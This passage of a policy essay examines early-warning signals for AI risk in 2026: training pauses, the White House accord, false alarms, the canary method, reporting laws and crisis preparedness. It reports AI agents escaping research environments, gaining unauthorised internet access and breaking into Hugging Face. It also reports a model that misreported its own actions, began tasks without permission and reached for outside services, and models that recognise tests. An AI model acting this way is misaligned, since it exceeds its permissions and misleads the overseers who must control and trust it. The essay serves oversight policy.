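OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

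In September a research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to set teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments, and some did. The agents also found previously unknown flaws in software that other organisations use, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers. OpenAI itself decided that it was safe to resume, and training restarted on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

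Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, because the model was due for release in October and was better than its predecessor at writing and at long tasks. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model misreported its own actions more often than the previous version, sometimes started tasks without permission, and tried to use outside services when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model fell somewhat short of the company's standard.

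If Anyone Builds It criticises AI companies for usually just retraining a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less, whereas NASA's engineers traced the Apollo 1 fire to its probable cause. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training but also planned research into the causes of the problems. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model. Because GPT-6.2 seems better at telling when it is being tested, it is hard to know whether the bad behaviour has gone or is only less visible.

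Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its own rule. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this promise in the February 2026 version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning has some force, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if every company reasons like this, none of them will stop. A threshold is also meant to bind people who will later have good commercial reasons to carry on, and the change defeats much of that purpose.

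Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. That pause, like both of OpenAI's training pauses, followed an actual intrusion or escape. So in 2026, incidents stopped more work than thresholds did, which is worrying if the next incident is much worse.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that another weakness is that the policies set out what each company will do on its own, but not how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together. In a crisis, they might be discussing this for the first time. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people preferred to cooperate, but stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each organisation files its planned response to given scenarios,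 perhaps with a sum of money that it loses if it fails to act.

### How governments reacted

In September 2026 the heads of the AI companies asked for restraint before the US government did. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. President Trump does not share the fear of losing control of AI and says that nobody can hold back its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

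Four days later, and 11 weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor are each to check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors is to make sure that any problems are fixed.

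The accord is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Some American states already have laws that require reporting.

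A public promise can still have legal effects. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks its promise. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) adds that such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign. The Cato Institute also welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors, which avoids a government licensing system. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

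Other measures required less of the companies. An executive order signed on the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and placed no duties on private firms. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the force's members. The force's stated task is to keep the United States ahead in the technology.

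On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met the companies and set dates for their promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The dates make the promises easier to check, but outside testing was already among the promises made in July 2023. The US government has responded to the agents' break-ins faster than it has responded to most technologies, and so far it has left the decisions to the companies.

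### What false alarms cost

Anyone who acts on early signs will sometimes act on false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 imagined futures, even the strong sign would be a false alarm 36% of the time, and the weak one 82% of the time.

Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Research on disaster warnings suggests that the effect is real but limited. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, when about three in four warnings were false. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. By contrast, *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether coastal residents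 in the Carolinas evacuated for later hurricanes.

The wording of a warning also affects whether people act on it. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people use forecasts of freezing weather to decide whether to salt roads. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference to their decisions, but telling them the probability of freezing helped more. OpenAI's statement in August that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level was closer to giving a probability than were headlines calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

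The comparison with weather has limits. Residents learn within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was right, and they may hear dozens in their lives. Nobody can yet say whether the 2023 letter was a false alarm, because it was about the dangers of systems that developers hadn't built. People may therefore judge those who warn about AI by their reputation or politics rather than their record.

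The cost of a precaution should include the trust lost if the warning behind it proves false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a real warning will come later, and that heeding it would save $5 billion. If a false alarm now makes officials 10 percentage points less likely to listen, the expected cost of that lost trust is 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 billion, or $100 million. Low-regret measures, such as hiring a security team, largely avoid this cost because they are easy to justify even if no attack comes.

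### Which cases support whom

The delay of GPT-2, the pauses in training and the decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra support Grace's view, because in each case people gave something up while others still disputed the danger. The 2023 letter supports her view that individuals can gradually make concern respectable, but the laboratories carried on, which supports Yudkowsky's view that respectable concern may change little.

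The Hugging Face breach is the closest thing to a fire alarm so far. It prompted action within weeks, as Grace would expect, but it didn't produce the agreement that Yudkowsky thinks a real alarm would bring. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and the president did not. Anthropic's abandoned pledge also supports Yudkowsky's pessimism, because the pledge was an alarm the company had built for itself. The release of GPT-6 Astra is more mixed evidence, since the threshold did lead to restrictions.

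Overall, Grace has been more accurate about whether people act on warnings, and Yudkowsky about whether they come to agree. The record is less informative about how much they would give up, because the known pauses lasted weeks and the companies chose when to end them. No leading developer has yet accepted a lasting loss of competitive position because of a warning, and the slowdown that Christiano and Irving want could require that.

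## Which signals a policymaker should watch

A government that wants to act before the next break-in by AI agents has to choose signals that change before the damage starts, and decide how it will respond when they do.

### The canary method

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas harmed the birds before it harmed people. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) proposes a way to find AI developments that could give similar warning. The method starts with the event people want warning of, such as AI matching the average adult at the mental work jobs require. Experts then identify milestones on the way to that event, preferably by answering questions within their own field. For example, a machine learning researcher can describe the limits of current methods, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack.

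The experts then draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, because progress on them could soon lead to progress on many other abilities.

Five milestones from Cremer and Whittlestone's own map show how this works:

| Milestone | Leads directly to | Direct arrows | All later milestones |
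|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising experience compactly | Flexible memory | 1 | 4 |
| Flexible memory: storing, finding and updating knowledge | The three milestones below | 3 | 3 |
| Learning continuously | – | 0 | 0 |
| Revising old knowledge in the light of new facts | – | 0 | 0 |
| Acting where rewards come long after actions | – | 0 | 0 |

Flexible memory has the most direct arrows, so it is the canary. But a machine must be able to summarise its experience before it can develop flexible memory, so all four other milestones depend on that ability. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), which presents a later version of the method, therefore also counts bottlenecks as canaries. A bottleneck is a milestone on the only path to an important later one.

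For their trial, the two researchers interviewed 25 experts, mostly in machine learning and computer science but also in fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. They turned the limitations the experts named into 34 milestones. They call the results preliminary because they drew the map themselves instead of bringing experts together to do it. The two canaries in the first version were flexible memory and "symbol-like representations", the ability to treat parts of an experience as separate items that can be recombined. The later version added reasoning about things no one can see, such as other people's intentions.

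Flexible memory still looks like a good signal to watch. It is easy to test, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in 2025. GPT-6 Astra did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when scaffolding preserved its earlier reasoning, which fits the proposed link from memory to acting in difficult environments. Symbol-like representations have been less useful as a signal. Cremer and Whittlestone expected them to support grammar and mathematics, and models have become very good at both, but researchers still disagree about whether models have such representations, and an official couldn't have used them as a warning without an agreed test.

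Another of their examples shows how a canary can give a false alarm. If people stop talking to political bots once they notice they are talking to a machine, then an improvement in models' conversation would be a warning sign of election manipulation. Models became fluent, but the manipulation many people predicted did not follow, perhaps because changing votes was hard for other reasons.

Cremer and Whittlestone think it is better to watch a few false warning signs than to miss a real one. They also warn that a good map could help developers find the fastest route to dangerous abilities, and that some warning signs may leave little time to respond.

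### RAND's five areas

The canary method requires experts to know how abilities build on one another. Sarma and colleagues instead suggest that officials track five broad areas, each relevant to a dispute about where AI is heading. Several of their status entries are already out of date.

| Area | The dispute it bears on | Status in early 2026 | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Whether current methods can produce real reasoning | Well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
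| Automation of AI research | Whether AI will speed up its own development | AI makes researchers more productive, but people direct the work | Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast, and people still direct the work |
| Economic value | How quickly new abilities change the economy | Some workers gain, but national statistics show no effect | More firms use AI, but most report little effect on output |
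| Spending on computing | Whether larger models will keep getting better | Leading training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Total spending on data centres has risen sharply |
| Sensitive abilities | Whether models can act on dangerous knowledge | Limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Agents have taken over a simulated network and broken into real companies |

The entry on reasoning went out of date fastest, because GPT-6 Astra passed both tests within about seven months. The entry on sensitive abilities is out of date on cyberattacks, but the evidence on biology has changed much less. The economic entry has held up best, as people who expect slow adoption would have predicted.

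Spending is harder to interpret. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This total includes buildings and chips for every purpose, so it is a poor guide to the cost of training one model. Sarma and colleagues rate computing trends and investment as highly robust signals, meaning they are consistent and come from independent sources. But a robust signal can still be weak evidence of danger, because investors would pay for data centres even if they were wrong to believe that AI was about to transform the economy.

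Sarma and colleagues also give two examples of developments that should make a government revisit its plans: AI completing software projects several weeks long on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Whether agents have already reached the first trigger depends on its wording. Claude agents ported Bun in 11 days, but they had the old program as a guide. Agents have not shown they can reliably do the same for an ordinary project, where someone also has to decide what to build. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, five times the task length at which METR's measurements became unreliable in May.

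The second trigger is also ambiguous. If the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with only high-level supervision kept rising as fast as it did from March to August, it would pass 50% in January 2027. By a looser definition that counts code, AI had already passed 50% by May, when it was writing most of the company's code. Officials should settle the definition now, because once the number matters, companies and their critics will each prefer the one that suits them.

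### Automatic responses

Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic policy responses to these indicators. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and reached near-top scores on benchmarks meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their importance when a model reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. The researchers think indicators are most useful for regular assessment and for giving officials a shared vocabulary.

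The history of exams and benchmarks is weaker evidence against trip wires than it seems, because no government had promised to act when a model passed the bar exam. The case for if-then commitments depends on making that promise beforehand. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such a commitment settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when the danger will come. An agency can therefore hire staff and obtain legal powers before it needs them.

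Mengesha and colleagues also describe the weaknesses of this approach. Developers' thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Disagreement about where a threshold lies can block action altogether, as it has in climate negotiations.

Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research has caused this kind of disagreement. METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further and said the acceleration threshold appeared to have been crossed. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as promising that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Even a carefully written threshold is hard to enforce when it is this uncertain whether models have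 crossed it.

Sarma and colleagues are therefore right about signals that are noisy and need interpretation, such as the speed of research or the effect of AI on jobs. If-then commitments work better when the signal is clear, delay would be dangerous and the first response is easy to reverse. For example, a developer could promise to halt a test for three days whenever an agent leaves its permitted network. If each halt cost $2 million and four out of five alarms proved harmless, the developer would pay $10 million for each real problem it caught, which would be cheap compared with another attack on the scale of the Hugging Face breach.

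A government can also combine the two approaches by making the first step automatic and leaving later ones to judgement. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI took a similar approach in a voluntary framework in July 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that a model approaching one of the framework's "yellow lines" needs stronger protection and extra oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on its further development or release.

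### Ten signals compared

A useful signal should distinguish dangerous futures from harmless ones and appear early enough to act on. It should also be hard for a company or a model to manipulate, and someone outside the company should be able to see it. Officials should know which decision it would change. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence from each field.

| Signal | How well it separates dangerous futures from harmless ones | Lead time | Resistance to gaming | Who can observe it | Decision it should inform |
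|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay quality | Poorly | None, since models already satisfy markers | Low | Anyone | Exams and admissions |
| New proofs checked in Lean | Poorly in general, better for encryption | Months to years | High, if someone checks the theorem's wording | Anyone with the files | Upgrading encryption |
| Time horizons | Moderately | Months | Medium, since models can cheat | METR and developers | When to review existing plans |
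| Speed of AI research | Well, if it keeps rising | Months to years | Low when companies report it themselves | Developers and the evaluators they admit | Whether to slow development |
| Simulated cyberattacks | Well, for computer attacks | Months | Medium, since models may recognise tests | Government testers and developers | Access to models and repair of networks |
| Laboratory trials in biology | Well, if the trial is large enough | Months, minus the time the trial takes | High | Whoever runs the trial | Safeguards before release |
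| Unauthorised actions by agents | Well, for poor control by developers | Short | Low, since companies may miss or withhold them | Developers and victims | Pausing tests or training |
| Models recognising tests | Moderately | Months | Low | Developers and evaluators | How far to trust other safety tests |
| Young workers' employment | Poorly so far | Little, since losses may have begun | High | Statistical agencies | Training and benefits |
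| Firms' use of AI | Poorly for security, moderately for jobs | A year or more | Medium, since the wording of surveys matters | Statistical agencies | Labour and education policy |

The speed of AI research is probably the most important signal, because a faster pace would shorten the warning time that all the others give. It is also among the hardest for outsiders to see. Kwa had to infer it from how much code Anthropic produces, using assumptions that some of his colleagues dispute. Sarma and colleagues expect such outside estimates to be far less reliable than standardised monitoring inside the companies.

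Surveys of employees are a cheaper source of evidence. METR (2026) calls them useful but flawed, because people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. A change between two surveys may be more informative than either result alone. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees' average estimate of how much AI multiplied their productivity doubled in a few months. If they exaggerated by the same factor both times, the true multiplier also doubled. But polls this informal are weak evidence even of a change.

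Biology trials are the best way to find out whether models help people do dangerous laboratory work, but they are slow. By the time the results of the 2025 trial with novices came out, much better models were available. In that trial, 6.6% of the participants working without language models succeeded. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the 2025 trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A government could plan such a trial in advance and repeat it with trained biologists whenever a much stronger model appeared.

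The number of unauthorised actions can also be misleading. If incidents doubled while agents did four times as many tasks, the rate per task would have halved. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. Officials need to know the number of incidents, how much work the agents did, and how the company searched for problems.

Once a signal affects policy or sales, developers have a reason to influence it. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard but released a substantially different one. A company seeking customers will usually prefer a high score, but one that would have to pause above a certain level of danger may prefer a low score. Officials should therefore be suspicious of high scores in advertisements and low scores in safety reports.

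### Matching the signal to the decision

Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should respond to what models have been shown to do. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody outside the company that built it can use it. Governments therefore need access to models before release, and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Officials also have to consider what else an attacker would need, and whether defenders could act first.

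Policymakers can wait for changes in employment, wages and productivity before acting if the systems for benefits and retraining already exist and jobs disappear over several years. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI quickly automated many kinds of office work, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs might not appear soon enough. A labour ministry should therefore use AI's progress to decide how large a programme to design, and employment data to decide how much of it to use.

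They argue that support for research and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and restarting it is expensive. They also recommend asking forecasters conditional questions. A minister who knows only that there is a 20% chance of a major AI-assisted attack has little guidance on what to do. It would help more to know that the chance was 20% under the present policy and 12% if hospitals received money to repair their networks.

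Policymakers can do harm by applying a signal to the wrong decision. Slow adoption by firms is a good reason not to rush out an emergency jobs programme, but it doesn't justify delaying repairs to a power company's computers. The Navier–Stokes proof is much more relevant to whether encryption is safe than to how many accountants a country will need.

### What companies have to report

Most of the early signals come from inside AI companies, so governments depend on reporting rules to see them.

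| Place | Main duty | Reporting of incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Under the Code of Practice, two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
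| New York | Publish and follow a similar framework | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China | Register public services that could influence opinion, and pass a security assessment before release | Required, with official guidance on four levels of severity | Registration and assessment in force since August 2023 |

Zhang and colleagues describe most of these rules. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI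 Models* (2026) gives the starting date of the New York law.

The Code also requires developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds it. This estimate could give a government more time to prepare than an incident report would, though a company may not know how fast its own research will go.

California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release. China's rules mostly concern content, discrimination and people's rights. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous abilities.

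Short reporting deadlines help only if the company notices the problem. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. If a five-day limit had started at that discovery, the report could have arrived two weeks after the attack began. A regulator that wanted earlier warning would also need rules on how closely companies monitor their agents.

### Outside evaluators

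Self-reporting works better if someone checks it. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR published a much better measurement of the pace. Lorica notes, however, that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could tell readers when redactions had removed important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

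Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could help competitors, is a fair argument against publishing them but a much weaker one against showing them to a regulator that must keep them secret. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but it can look inside a company only with the company's permission. A law could give evaluators access without that permission and let them send officials the full evidence, even when the public sees a shorter version.

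*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends placing auditors permanently inside AI companies, as the United States does with inspectors at nuclear power plants. It also recommends that officials regularly interview developers' employees, and that there be a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies. In one of its scenarios, an AI system makes research two to three times as fast, and its successor makes it ten times as fast before the company loses control. Some employees are worried but don't know which official to tell. In such a case, officials might learn of the danger from an interview or a hotline call before any benchmark shows it. The scenario is fictional, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is already close to the scenario's first stage.

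### A body that puts the signals together

Even if every company reported honestly, someone would have to combine the reports. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to discuss incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of foreign models. They would write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanation, with the evidence for and against it. One senior White House official would receive the assessment and could order more tests or convene an emergency response. Easterly thinks this would require no new agency or law.

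She recalls the warnings that preceded the September 11 attacks and the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Those examples make warnings seem more reliable than they are, because people rarely remember memos about disasters that didn't happen. A council that looks for the most dangerous explanation every week will find one every week, so it should attach a probability to each warning and later check how often its warnings were right. The official can then learn how seriously to take the next one.

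A national council would also miss much of what happens in foreign laboratories. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework on AI risks by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He wanted it "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). In July, the Strategic Foresight Group had proposed common safety standards, testing before release and incident reports within 72 hours (Free Press Journal, *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*, 2026).

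Robert Trager of Oxford University, writing in Foreign Affairs in December, sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. He proposes a new international body, modelled partly on those that govern global finance, to set AI standards. Common standards could at least help governments compare incident reports from different countries.

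### Whether the state could respond

A warning is of little use to a government that can't act on it. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments spend less effort ranking risks by likelihood and more on identifying the abilities they would need in many different crises. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid.

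Their method begins with scenarios in four areas: computer attacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI, and the concentration of power. In each area they vary three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether someone intends the harm, which gives eight combinations. They then list actions a government might have to take, such as stopping the use of a model or shutting down the computers it runs on. For each scenario, assessors judge whether each action would help, whether the government could carry it out in time, whether anything else could replace it, and how much harm it would do to others.

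The pilot rated only 13 of 65 government abilities, with at most two assessments of each, so its results are tentative. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. When the researchers counted only actions that would decide the outcome, stopping the use of a model came first, but it did so in only 32% of scenarios. A government that prepared only for the most common needs could therefore lack the ability that would decide the outcome of a particular crisis.

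Loss of control was especially demanding, since some scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each of those 12, it would have only a 28% chance of having them all. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, which officials could use to find out who would detect a runaway model, who could order a data centre to shut it down, and whether the law allows such an order.
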